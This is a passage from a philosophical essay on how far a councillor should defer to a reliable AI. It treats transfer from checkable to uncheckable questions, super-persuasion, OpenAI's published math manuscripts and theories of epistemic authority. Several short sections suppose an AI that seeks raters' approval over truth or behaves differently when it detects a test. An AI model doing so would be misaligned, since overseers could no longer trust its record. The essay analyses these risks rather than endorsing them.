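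Finnveden's scheme is more useful to the council for the second bridge than for the charge. The bridge question is a forecast, and the scheme moves in steps from predicting next week's traffic to predicting traffic in forty years, but none of those steps helps to judge whether the charge is fair. Shulman's proposal tries to cover ethics, but it has fewer data points and needs a larger extrapolation at the end.

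### When there is little feedback to learn from

AI has improved fastest in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts automatically. Pessimists about transfer conclude that AI will keep improving quickly wherever feedback is quick and easy to get, and will lag behind in philosophy and long-term strategy. They add that persuasion also provides quick feedback, so AI could get very good at sounding right on subjects where it is often wrong. Forethought gives further reasons to expect uneven progress. Compared with understanding the world, building technology is easier to describe with precise mathematics, easier to split into separate parts, and less political. The council's questions are hard by all of these standards.

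The best reply is that AI can learn from feedback that doesn't come from outcomes. Marchal and colleagues point to AI judges that mark answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developers can use these judges to train AI in fields where no program can check the answer, though what the AI learns can only be as good as the criteria.

Experiments that train AI on easy questions and test it on hard ones give some idea of how far its skills transfer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on others. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier.

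*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained Qwen models on 802 small problems and tested them on larger ones of the same kind. Every training method except the most basic one improved results on the larger problems. The models had more trouble when the same kind of problem came in a different form, although two-stage training helped a good deal. The difficulty with new forms matters more for the council, because the fairness question differs from the bridge question in kind as well as in difficulty.

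The hard questions in both studies had known answers, because otherwise nobody could have measured the results. The studies therefore show how reliability declines as checkable questions get harder. Anyone who applies these findings to questions about fairness is again inferring from questions that can be checked to ones that cannot.

### When approval replaces truth

If developers can't reward an AI for being right, they tend to reward it for answers that people like. Forethought notes that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. The council's AI might therefore have learned which answers about fairness satisfy its raters. Its record on traffic would not reveal this. Raters who have seen the traffic counter's reading will approve of the correct number, so an AI that seeks approval will give the same answers to checkable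 questions as one that seeks the truth.

Researchers hope to solve this with *scalable oversight*, which means improving people's ability to grade the answers, usually by giving them AI to help. For example, an AI might break a long argument into claims small enough for a person to check, and the person could then check a few at random.

A result from mathematics suggests that AI agents can usefully check each other's work. Shurui Liu's research group at Stanford works with a system called OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding any errors, while OSVerify found one despite running on an older model than one of the three. The way the agents worked together seems to have mattered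 more than how advanced the model was. But this is one case, chosen by someone with a stake in the system. This kind of oversight is also easier in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step follows. If one agent objected that the AI's argument about the charge gave too little weight to the estate, another agent would have no agreed way to test the objection.

An AI may also behave differently when it detects a test, and it could easily tell that a question about next March's traffic can be scored. Shulman responds that an AI trained to predict events accurately needs some internal representation of what is actually happening, and he thinks researchers could learn to find it and read the AI's answers from it. This would help with questions of fact, but it is less clear that it would help with questions of fairness. To predict how people will vote, an AI has to represent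 what they believe is fair, but it can predict every vote correctly without representing whether those beliefs are right.

### Arguments that work whether or not they are true

The councillor might try to avoid the problem by ignoring the AI's record and judging its arguments for herself. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that this may not work. It claims that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that, because of difficulties in training, AI may well not be reliably truthful. If both claims are true, finding an argument convincing will no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

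Philosophers call this *undercutting defeat*. The councillor would lose her reason for thinking the charge fair, without gaining a reason to think it unfair. If the AI could write an argument for either side that would convince her nine times out of ten, her being convinced would be no evidence for either side. If true conclusions convinced her 90 per cent of the time and false ones 45 per cent, being convinced would be some evidence, and should raise her confidence from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. Everyday debate depends on a difference like this, which exists because it is usually harder to make a good case for something false.

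If the paper is right, super-persuasive AI would reduce the councillor's rational room even if she never deferred to it. The problem would extend to other people's arguments, since she often couldn't tell whether an AI had written them. The paper adds that such systems could encourage motivated reasoning, because anyone could ask for an excellent argument for what they already wanted to believe. An AI could have these effects without meaning to deceive, since a well-meaning AI with mistaken views about ethics would be just as convincing.

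The best reply is that it may be easier to persuade people of true claims than false ones. Finnveden suggests comparing how good an AI is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything. In 2024 he cited a test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true claims. He also supports a proposal to train AI systems to manipulate people in experiments, so that people can learn to recognise the techniques. But researchers can measure the advantage of true claims only on questions where they know the answer. For the reply to hold in ethics, the advantage would also have to be as large there.

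### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and that most of the results followed one fixed procedure. OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had such a translation.

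This is close to a real test of the transfer inference. The same model produced the checked and unchecked results, mostly in the same way and all in the same subject, so the second step of the argument is about as secure as it could be. Mathematicians can also go through the unchecked proofs later and find out whether the inference was right, which isn't possible with a verdict on fairness.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre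 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that counts only problems found in the first few days. Some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, and none had been peer reviewed when Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the families later that month in *What the Machine Invented*.

Liu reports that when OSVerify looked more closely at 11 of the manuscripts, it found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's model had overlooked. If those 11 were a random sample, at least three-quarters of the manuscripts would probably contain a mistake. But the sample may not have been random, and a proof with a mistake can often be repaired. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors,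 possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would make it easier to judge how often it succeeds.

The checked results may also be a misleading guide to the unchecked ones. Proofs with gaps are harder to translate into Lean, so the translated results were probably more likely to be right in the first place. Similarly, an organisation that checked only the easiest of its AI's answers to check would overestimate how reliable the rest were.

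Even a proof that passes the computer's check can fail to show what people think it shows. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the claim in the paper. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated statements from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

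A similar dispute followed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids that OpenAI released in September. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version didn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI also said it had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a famous problem in mathematical physics. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced. If so, the computer checked the proof of a different claim from the one in the headlines.

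People without the right training have little chance of judging whether an AI's mathematical results are correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes how a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When Lee asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's release, it called one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". A layperson who consulted both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model that produced the results would get opposite answers, and would need an expert to choose between them.

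Still, mathematicians can sometimes accept an AI's answer without trusting the AI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Liu reports that he released it as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Nobody will read the whole file, but people only need to check that the program that verifies Lean proofs works and that the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a tiny part of the file, is accurate. If both are right, the AI's record and honesty don't matter. The council has no such program for checking whether the charge is fair, so for that answer it has to rely on the transfer inference or its own judgement.

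## Whether a more reliable source makes one's own reasoning redundant

Suppose the councillor knew that the AI was right more often than she was on exactly the kind of question in front of her. She could still work out her own answer, but philosophers disagree about whether that answer should affect what she believes.

### The preemption view

When two neighbours take a quarrel over a fence to an arbitrator, her ruling replaces their own arguments rather than being weighed alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that political authority works like this, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. On her *preemption view*, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces a person's other reasons. She thinks people can remember those other reasons but should no longer base the belief on them.

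Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, splits the view into two demands. The first is that someone who learns that an authority disagrees with her should adopt its opinion, including its degree of confidence. The second is that she should replace her own reasons with the single reason that the authority holds that opinion. The councillor could accept only the first demand, becoming exactly as confident as the AI about the bridge while still counting what she recorded on her mornings beside the road among her reasons.

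The main support for preemption is the *track-record argument*, which Zagzebski took from Raz. A person who always follows an authority more reliable than she is will be right as often as it is. If she follows it only sometimes, she will do worse, because it will be right in most of the cases where she departs from it. Raz wrote that when he endorses the authority's judgment, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". The authority has to be clearly more reliable, however. Jäger notes that we wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time.

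Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his *principle of epistemic deference*, we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He used the principle to discuss which values people should give such a system, a question whose answer they can't check. He suggested that they describe in general terms what they are looking for and let the system work out the details.

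### An AI at 95 per cent and a councillor at 70

The track-record argument is easy to test with invented numbers. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the councillor is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, 1,000 questions would turn out like this:

| | Councillor right | Councillor wrong |
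|---|---|---|
| AI right | 665 | 285 |
| AI wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions (32 per cent), and the AI is right on 285 of those (89 per cent). If the councillor knows only that they disagree, she should go with the AI. Suppose she overrides it in a random quarter of their disagreements, perhaps on days when she feels sure of herself. She gains about 9 right answers and loses about 71, so her accuracy falls from 95 to about 88.8 per cent.

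Raz's argument therefore holds for verdicts but not for confidence. The councillor and the AI agree on 680 questions and are right on 665 of them, so when they agree she can be about 97.8 per cent confident. If she replaced her own reasons with the AI's verdict, she would be 95 per cent confident every time. If she weighed both, she would give the same answers but be more confident when they agreed and less confident when they didn't. Her average Brier score would improve from 0.0475 to about 0.0458 (lower is better).

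That is a small improvement, but it could change what the council does. Suppose the AI recommends a contract that would cost the town ten times as much if the AI is wrong as it would save if the AI is right. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is right is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. A councillor who has replaced her own reasons with the AI's recommendation is always 95 per cent confident that it is right, so she always votes to sign. A councillor who weighs the recommendation together with her own reasons votes to sign when her confidence is 97.8 per cent and against when it is 89 per cent, and on average the town is better off as a result. Her reasoning can therefore change how she votes, even though it never changes which answer she thinks is more likely.

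### What could outweigh the AI

We can use odds to work out how many dissenters it takes to outweigh the AI. The AI is right 19 times for each time it is wrong, so the odds for its answer are 19 to 1. The odds for the councillor's opposing answer are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. When people's mistakes are independent, their odds multiply. Three dissenters who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach only 12.7 to 1, so when all three disagree with the AI, it is still right 60 per cent of the time. Four reach 29.6 to 1, and when all four disagree with the AI, they are right about 61 per cent of the time. With these numbers, that would happen on only about 2 per cent of questions.

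In effect, the AI has about three and a half votes and each person has one. Fifteen people like the councillor, voting by simple majority, would be right about 95 per cent of the time, the same as the AI alone. If the council added the AI's three and a half votes to theirs, the combined vote would be right about 98.3 per cent of the time. So even when one person's reasoning adds almost nothing to the AI's, the reasoning of fifteen people can make the decision more accurate, provided they reach their views before seeing the AI's answer and don't all make the same mistakes.

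The example also assumes that the AI is equally reliable on every question. In practice it will be surer of some answers than others, and if it is calibrated, people can use its stated confidence to tell where their own reasoning can matter. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance that a repair will finish on time, and the councillor independently concludes that it won't. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, combining the two judgements gives a 61 per cent chance that the repair will be late, so her reasoning changes the verdict.

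Evidence that the AI lacks can have the same effect even when the AI is confident. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that fewer than 500 cars a day will come into the centre from the estate next autumn, but a manager at the bus company has told the councillor privately that the estate's only bus will stop running in June. Suppose also that the councillor is 40 times as likely to hear this when the forecast is wrong as when it is right. The odds are then 40 to 19 against the forecast, which gives it a 68 per cent chance of being wrong. But once the news is public, the councillor can tell the AI and ask it to forecast again, in which case she contributes a fact and the AI does the reasoning.

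### When the AI has already used her evidence

Philosophers often express deference to an expert as an equation:

P(*p* | the source says *x*) = *x*

This means that if the councillor learned only that the source gives *p* a probability of *x*, she would give it the same probability. If the AI puts the chance that the repair will finish on time at 80 per cent, she does too.

The equation doesn't make her own reasoning redundant, however. The clerk who gives every repair a 30 per cent chance of overrunning satisfies it, because three in ten do. But if the councillor knows that the contractor on Mill Lane has just gone bankrupt, she should be much more pessimistic about Mill Lane than the clerk is. For her evidence *E* to add nothing, a stronger condition has to hold:

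P(*p* | the source says *x*, and *E*) = *x*

When this is true, the source *screens off* her evidence. The hours a pupil spent revising are evidence about whether the pupil passed, but they add nothing for someone who has seen the mark. Similarly, a calibrated AI screens off the councillor's traffic count if it has already given the count its proper weight.

If she adjusted the AI's estimate to reflect the count, she would be using the count twice. Suppose the count alone would make her 70 per cent confident that the bridge needs widening, and the AI has combined it with all the other evidence and arrived at 80 per cent. Multiplying the AI's odds of 4 to 1 by her own 7 to 3 would take her to about 90 per cent, but her confidence should be 80 per cent.

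How much a person's own reasoning can add to an AI's answer depends on what the AI knows as well as on how often it is right. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time but lacks her evidence, she can still add something. She has nothing to add to an AI that has all her evidence and uses it properly, even if it is right only 75 per cent of the time.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that an AI that admits it could be mistaken need not leave people more room to form their own beliefs. They call an expert *modest* if it isn't certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to, and the first equation fails for modest experts. Suppose the AI is only 70 per cent sure that its reading of the evidence is the best one. To follow the equation, the councillor must assume that this reading is the best and then copy all of the AI's probabilities, including the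 70 per cent. But she can't assume that the reading is the best and also be only 70 per cent sure that it is.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this lets someone defer to a source she knows is misleading. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the supposed expert gives whichever is true only a 20 per cent chance, so a coin toss would be a better guide. The source still passes the repaired test because, if it learned that its opinions were the expert's, it could work out which possibility was true.

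Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to a source means preferring to use its opinions rather than one's own for any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An AI that has doubts about itself can meet this standard, so those doubts are no reason for the councillor to go back to her own estimate.

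The standard can also apply to one subject at a time. Their example is a weather forecaster, whom people trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Within a subject, the source's numbers needn't be exactly right. Suppose an AI gives probabilities of 75 or 25 per cent, which are too cautious because the answer it favours is correct 90 per cent of the time. If the councillor has no idea herself, she would still do better to decide by the AI's numbers than by her own even odds.

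On this account, belief and power are hard to separate, even though an oracle only answers questions. If the councillor defers to the AI about whatever a vote depends on, she should also prefer to base that vote on its opinions, although she still casts it herself and applies those opinions to her own aims.

### The case for weighing everything

Most critics of preemption hold the *total evidence view*, on which an authority's opinion is a weighty piece of evidence that people should add to the evidence they already have. Jäger distinguishes critics who think preemption is never the right response, such as Jennifer Lackey, from more moderate critics like himself, who accept it in some cases. He thinks it may be right for someone who has no idea about a question and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

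The most direct objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without giving a reason. The instructor had apparently never considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good. But the instructor knew the route by heart, so Bocheński was probably sensible to follow him. The story shows that an authority can overlook a layperson's reasons, but not that the layperson should have acted on them.

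Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption against cases where the layperson clearly knows better. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that she should use her own evidence. But they argue that the case is no exception to preemption, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question is no longer within his area of authority. Jäger finds this odd, because it implies that the astronomer also loses his authority if she looks up and does see the comet. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends Constantin and Grundmann against some objections and argues that people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases.

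Which side is right makes little difference to the councillor. Both sides tell her to believe the traffic counter over the forecast once the reading is in. Both also say that her room to form her own belief depends on having a method for that particular question that is as good as the AI's, and before the reading she usually doesn't have one.

Katherine Dormandy objects that when someone has a reason to believe something and then learns that an authority believes it too, the two reasons together support it better than the authority's word alone. The rise from 95 to 97.8 per cent in the earlier example illustrates this. She applies this only where the two reasons are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. Preemptionists reply that an authority has often considered the layperson's reasons already, so using them again would count them twice.

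Jäger doubts that reply. If he holds a belief for some reason and learns that an authority holds it partly for the same reason, he has learned something new, and he doesn't see why he couldn't add this to the reason he already had. Whether he is right depends on what the authority tells him. If the AI gives a calibrated probability that already takes the councillor's traffic count into account, the count adds nothing. But if the AI answers only "yes", she can't tell whether it puts the probability of yes at 55 or 99 per cent. Her count also supports yes, which makes the higher figures more plausible, so she can be somewhat more confident even though the AI has already used the count.

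Lackey worries about people who choose the wrong authorities. Zagzebski lets people treat someone as an authority if they judge that believing that person makes them more likely to reach the truth, or more likely to form beliefs that survive their own careful reflection. Someone who grew up among white supremacists might sincerely judge that their leaders pass both tests. If he then replaced his own reasons with theirs, Lackey argues, he would have nothing left with which to correct them. Grundmann replies that a layperson can always check, without expertise in the subject, whether other authorities disagree, whether the supposed authority has made a logical mistake, and whether its claims conflict with what is known in another field. These checks would catch a doctor who suddenly prescribed 4,000 pills a day. Jäger answers that these checks might miss the problem in a thoroughly corrupt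 community. He prefers to define an authority as someone who really is better informed, which rules out the supremacists, but he admits that this won't help people recognise one.

For checkable questions, a public record of scored forecasts is a better answer to Lackey than any definition, but there is no such record for questions of fairness. If the councillor has taken the AI's moral advice for years and judges it by whether she still agrees with it after reflection, she may be testing it against opinions that came from the AI.

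Another objection is that preemption requires people to stop basing a belief on good reasons, which looks like a step backwards. Jäger adds that people may be psychologically unable to keep a reason in mind and think it a good one without using it. Preemption takes away the councillor's rational room, but she could still look for reasons to practise reasoning, like the treasurer with his sums. Whether people would do this for long, knowing that it made no difference, is a question about motivation.

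Arnon Keren defends preemption by arguing that to trust someone is to lower one's guard, and that holding on to one's own reasons is a way of keeping it up. Jäger answers that people can lower their guard without dropping it completely. He also points out that Keren explains what trusting someone involves but not when it is rational.

Wright, another critic, considers preemption from the authority's side. If an authority's belief should replace everyone else's reasons, it seems that the authority should also treat its belief as replacing any reasons they offer it. Wright regards that attitude as a vice, because it would make the authority unresponsive to reasons. An AI that worked this way would ignore the councillor's news about the bus. The town has good reason to want an AI that changes its forecasts when residents tell it something new, even if residents should usually defer to those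 forecasts.

### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Most philosophers wrote about authority with people in mind. On the usual account, an authority knows or understands much more than a layperson, but many philosophers think today's AI systems have no beliefs and so can't know anything. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes how Rico Hauswald responds to this. Hauswald notices that users relate to a large language model much as laypeople relate to an expert, and he sees three ways to deal with the resemblance: deny that the model is an authority, accept that it has beliefs, or change the account of authority.

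Hauswald changes the account by defining deference as taking facts about a source as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what to believe. These facts can be an expert's beliefs or an AI's outputs, as long as they are reliably connected to whether the claim is true. The town's AI would then count as an authority on traffic, whether or not it believes anything.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so on Hauswald's account they would be an authority on the tree's age. Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. He proposes that philosophers keep the human concepts and reason about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, unless a difference between them matters to the question. For instance, people choosing between two AI systems could compare their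 past records and look for signs of bias, as they already do with rival experts.

Bell may be right about the word "authority", but reliability is the part of authority that affects how much rational room a person has to form her own beliefs. Suppose someone guesses that a felled oak is 80 years old, then counts 130 rings. She should change her mind, even though the rings have no beliefs and aren't trying to tell her anything. Because the rings are so reliable, they leave her almost no rational room to form a different belief about the tree's age.

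Mizrahi gives two arguments against Hauswald. The first is that if language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense that they produce talk without regard for its truth, then their outputs don't reliably indicate truth. This is a serious worry about fluent answers on fairness, but it is less convincing for a forecaster whose answers have matched a traffic counter for six years. The second is that language models can't take responsibility for what they say, so they don't deserve the respect we give to authorities. This matters to a council that needs to hold someone responsible if a bridge is built in the wrong place, but the lack of a responsible person doesn't make an answer less likely to be true.

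*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, arguing against the idea that people have a duty to rely on highly accurate ones. Even if that is right, people can still be wrong to override a system they have no duty to rely on. The councillor who overrode the AI in a quarter of their disagreements would score 88.8 per cent whether the AI was an expert or a very good instrument.

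### Lange's middle position

Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities and asks how people should respond to them. He sees the attraction of preemption. An AI doesn't get tired, can improve much faster than a human expert, and may be under less social and financial pressure. But he argues that AI makes the standard objections stronger:

- Because an AI has such a good record and its workings are hard to see, users may assume that it has already considered everything they know, even when it hasn't.
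- People who live among the recommendations of such systems may find it very hard to tell when the systems are misleading them, because an AI doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a person might.
- Many AI systems give an answer without reasons. A doctor who replaced her own reasoning with an AI's diagnosis would have the verdict and no grounds for it that she could understand.

The hesitation point depends on the design of the system, since the AI forecasters that compete with people state a probability for every answer.

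Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, which he turns into a rule. A user should defer to an AI authority by default, but should withhold deference or reconsider it in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
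- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Lange claims three advantages for this view. Experts have to stay alert for exceptions, which should slow the loss of their skills. It gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when an exception applies. And it explains why people can be right to distrust an AI that hasn't been shown to be reliable. He adds that few current systems would qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical tests and doctors have a way to question odd results.

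In ordinary cases, though, none of the four conditions applies and the user defers, as preemption also requires. Most of the councillor's scope to form her own beliefs on checkable questions therefore has to come from the exceptions, which vary a good deal in how much scope they give her.

Evidence of bias can give the councillor reason to rely on her own judgement if the AI's errors are concentrated in one subject. Suppose one question in ten concerns the estate, and the AI is right on only 60 per cent of those and about 99 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent. If the councillor is right 70 per cent of the time on every subject, she should trust her own judgement about the estate and defer to the AI on everything else. But she can do this only if someone has scored the AI's answers about the estate separately, on enough questions to show the pattern. That scoring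 isn't possible for a question like fairness, where nobody can count the errors.

Consulting a second AI system can give the councillor's own reasoning a larger role than she might expect. If two systems are each right 95 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they will disagree on 9.5 per cent of questions. On those questions their answers cancel out, and the councillor's own view, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, is the best guide available. Her reasoning would therefore settle nearly one question in ten, compared with none if she consulted only one system. If both systems run on the same underlying model, they will disagree much less often, and her reasoning will settle far fewer questions.

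The novel-evidence condition fits the councillor who knows about the bus. It is also the easiest to misuse, because almost anyone who disagrees with an AI can think of something it might have missed. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 285 disagreements and wrong in 35, so overriding it improves her accuracy only if she is more than eight times as likely to do so when it is wrong as when it is right. Suppose she overrides the AI in 60 per cent of the disagreements where it was wrong and 10 per cent of those where it was right. She gains 21 right answers and loses about 28, which leaves her slightly less accurate than if she had always deferred. If she cuts the 10 per cent to 5 per cent, she loses only about 14, and her accuracy rises to about 95.7 per cent.

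Lange suggests that a user with new evidence can give it to the AI and ask for an updated answer. This is usually safer, since the AI's estimate of how much the evidence matters will probably be better than hers. But if she does this every time, she becomes one of the AI's sources and no longer reaches her own verdict. Her room to form her own beliefs rationally is then limited to the evidence she has that the AI lacks, and it shrinks whenever she shares some of that evidence.

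The domain condition, by contrast, means that people needn't defer on any question whose answer can't be checked independently, because an AI can't be validated on such questions. The council's two new questions, whether the charge is fair and what the town will need in forty years, both fall outside the validated domain. Under Lange's rule the councillor needn't defer on either, however good the AI's record on traffic becomes.

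That leaves people a good deal of room to reason for themselves, including on the questions they tend to care most about. But someone who consistently weighs their total evidence would still give the AI's answer some weight, even without deferring to it. Suppose the councillor thinks fairness has a right answer and is 70 per cent confident that the charge is unfair. The AI says it is fair. She thinks there is an even chance that the AI is as reliable about fairness as it is about traffic. If it is, she should be 89 per cent confident that the charge is fair, as in their other disagreements. If it isn't, she learns nothing from its answer and stays at 30 per cent. Averaging the two gives 59.5 per cent, so she should now lean towards thinking the charge fair. She should still lean towards thinking it unfair only if she puts the chance that the AI is reliable about fairness below about 34 per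 cent.

How much room people have to form their own beliefs also depends on who decides where the AI's validated domain ends. The vendor might hire panels to rate the AI's answers on housing, parking and taxes, and certify it for "municipal policy" because the panels liked the answers. If the council accepts the certificate, the charge falls inside the validated domain, and the councillor is supposed to defer to the AI on whether the charge is fair, although nobody has learned anything new about whether the AI is right.

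## Understanding and moral judgement when the answer comes from an AI

Suppose the charge is fair, and the councillor believes this on the basis of the AI's answer. Her belief is true and, if the AI is reliable about fairness, she has a good reason for it. Many philosophers think she still lacks something, and that the lack matters more on a moral question than on one about traffic.

### Knowing that and understanding why

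Two people can hold the same true belief when only one of them understands why it is true. Suppose an AI forecasts that 14,200 cars will cross a bridge next Tuesday. A councillor believes the forecast because she trusts the AI, and a traffic engineer believes it because she has worked it out herself. Then the council moves the weekly market from Tuesday to Saturday. The engineer knows that about 900 of those cars would have been going to the market, so she can say at once that the figure will drop to around 13,300, while the councillor has to ask the AI again.

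Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) is the best-known case against relying on other people's moral judgement. Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. As Routley (2024) summarises them in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow and give explanations of why it is wrong, reach that conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases.

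One way to test the last ability is to change the question slightly and see whether the person can answer it without the AI. For example, the councillor could be asked whether the charge would be fair if the estate's bus ran every fifteen minutes, or if the charge applied only before nine in the morning, when care workers are changing shifts. If she understands why the original charge is fair, she can say whether these changes matter and why, which she can't do if she has only the AI's verdict. Nobody has an answer key for the changed questions either, so the test shows whether she can reason from considerations to a conclusion, but not whether she has the right considerations.

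Someone who consults an AI can still come to understand the answer, because she can ask the AI to explain it. If she follows the explanation and believes the conclusion for the reasons given, she is no longer deferring. DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that language models understand nothing themselves but can still be powerful tools for helping individuals to understand. Textbooks also help people understand a subject without understanding it themselves.

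### Hila's argument about reliable answers

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable AI could erode understanding across a whole society, partly because it is reliable. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have *reflective knowledge* of something only if they have access to the reasons that show it is true. Someone who has followed a proof has it, and someone who accepts the theorem because mathematicians do does not.
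2. Nobody has time to gain reflective knowledge of more than a fraction of what they believe. They take the rest on trust, which works because specialists examine the reasons in their own fields.
3. Language models pass on conclusions that people have already reasoned out, without having access to the reasons themselves.
4. The more reliable a model becomes, the less incentive people have to reason through a task. Hila calls this a trade-off between AI performance and reasoning.
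5. If specialists also stop reasoning, there will be less justification behind what everyone takes on trust. The models will then have less reliable material to draw on.

OpenAI's model has produced mathematical proofs that nobody had written before, and a computer has checked many of them. The earlier claim that language models only pass on what people have already worked out now looks wrong. But Hila's worry about incentives doesn't depend on that claim, and if anything it is more serious when the AI can also find new answers.

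Hila supports the trade-off with the principle that people take the easiest route to information, rather than with measurements, and accepts that the trade-off will vary between people and tasks. Hila also allows that the process might correct itself, because people would have a new reason to think things through if the supply of reliable knowledge stagnated. But someone would have to notice the stagnation, which is harder once fewer people can follow the reasons.

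People already rely on experts in this way, apparently without harm. Commuters, for example, cross a bridge every day without knowing why it stays up. Hila uses the same example and agrees that the commuters are doing nothing wrong. It matters, though, that an engineer somewhere can explain the safety standards and revise them when materials change. A town where 40,000 residents defer to one engineer who understands the bridge still has the understanding it needs, but it may lose that understanding if she starts deferring to the AI too.

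Hila's argument is therefore much stronger against professionals who stop reasoning in their own field than against residents who ask an AI about someone else's. Experiments can measure how much skill professionals lose.

Hila proposes norms at three levels. Individuals would learn what language models are and resist taking an instant answer when they could gain knowledge by working for it. Employers and public institutions such as libraries would promote good uses and discourage bad ones. Laws, workplace rules and the design of the models would restrict harmful uses, especially in sensitive places such as schools.

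Design rules may be hard to sustain if people can switch to a product that just gives them the answer. A workplace rule looks more practical. The town could require its engineer to record her own estimate before she sees the AI's. She would keep practising, and the council would get a second opinion that the AI hadn't influenced.

### Taking moral answers on trust

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. He is happy to depend on the map app, but he thinks there is something wrong with depending on the moral app, even if moral questions have objectively true answers.

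Part of the difficulty is that "deferring about fairness" can mean several things. Howell distinguishes three:

- **Empirical deference:** the councillor takes the AI's word for what the charge would cost a care worker, then judges for herself whether that is fair.
- **Derivative deference:** she cares about both clean air and the estate, can't see how they balance, and lets the AI apply her own values.
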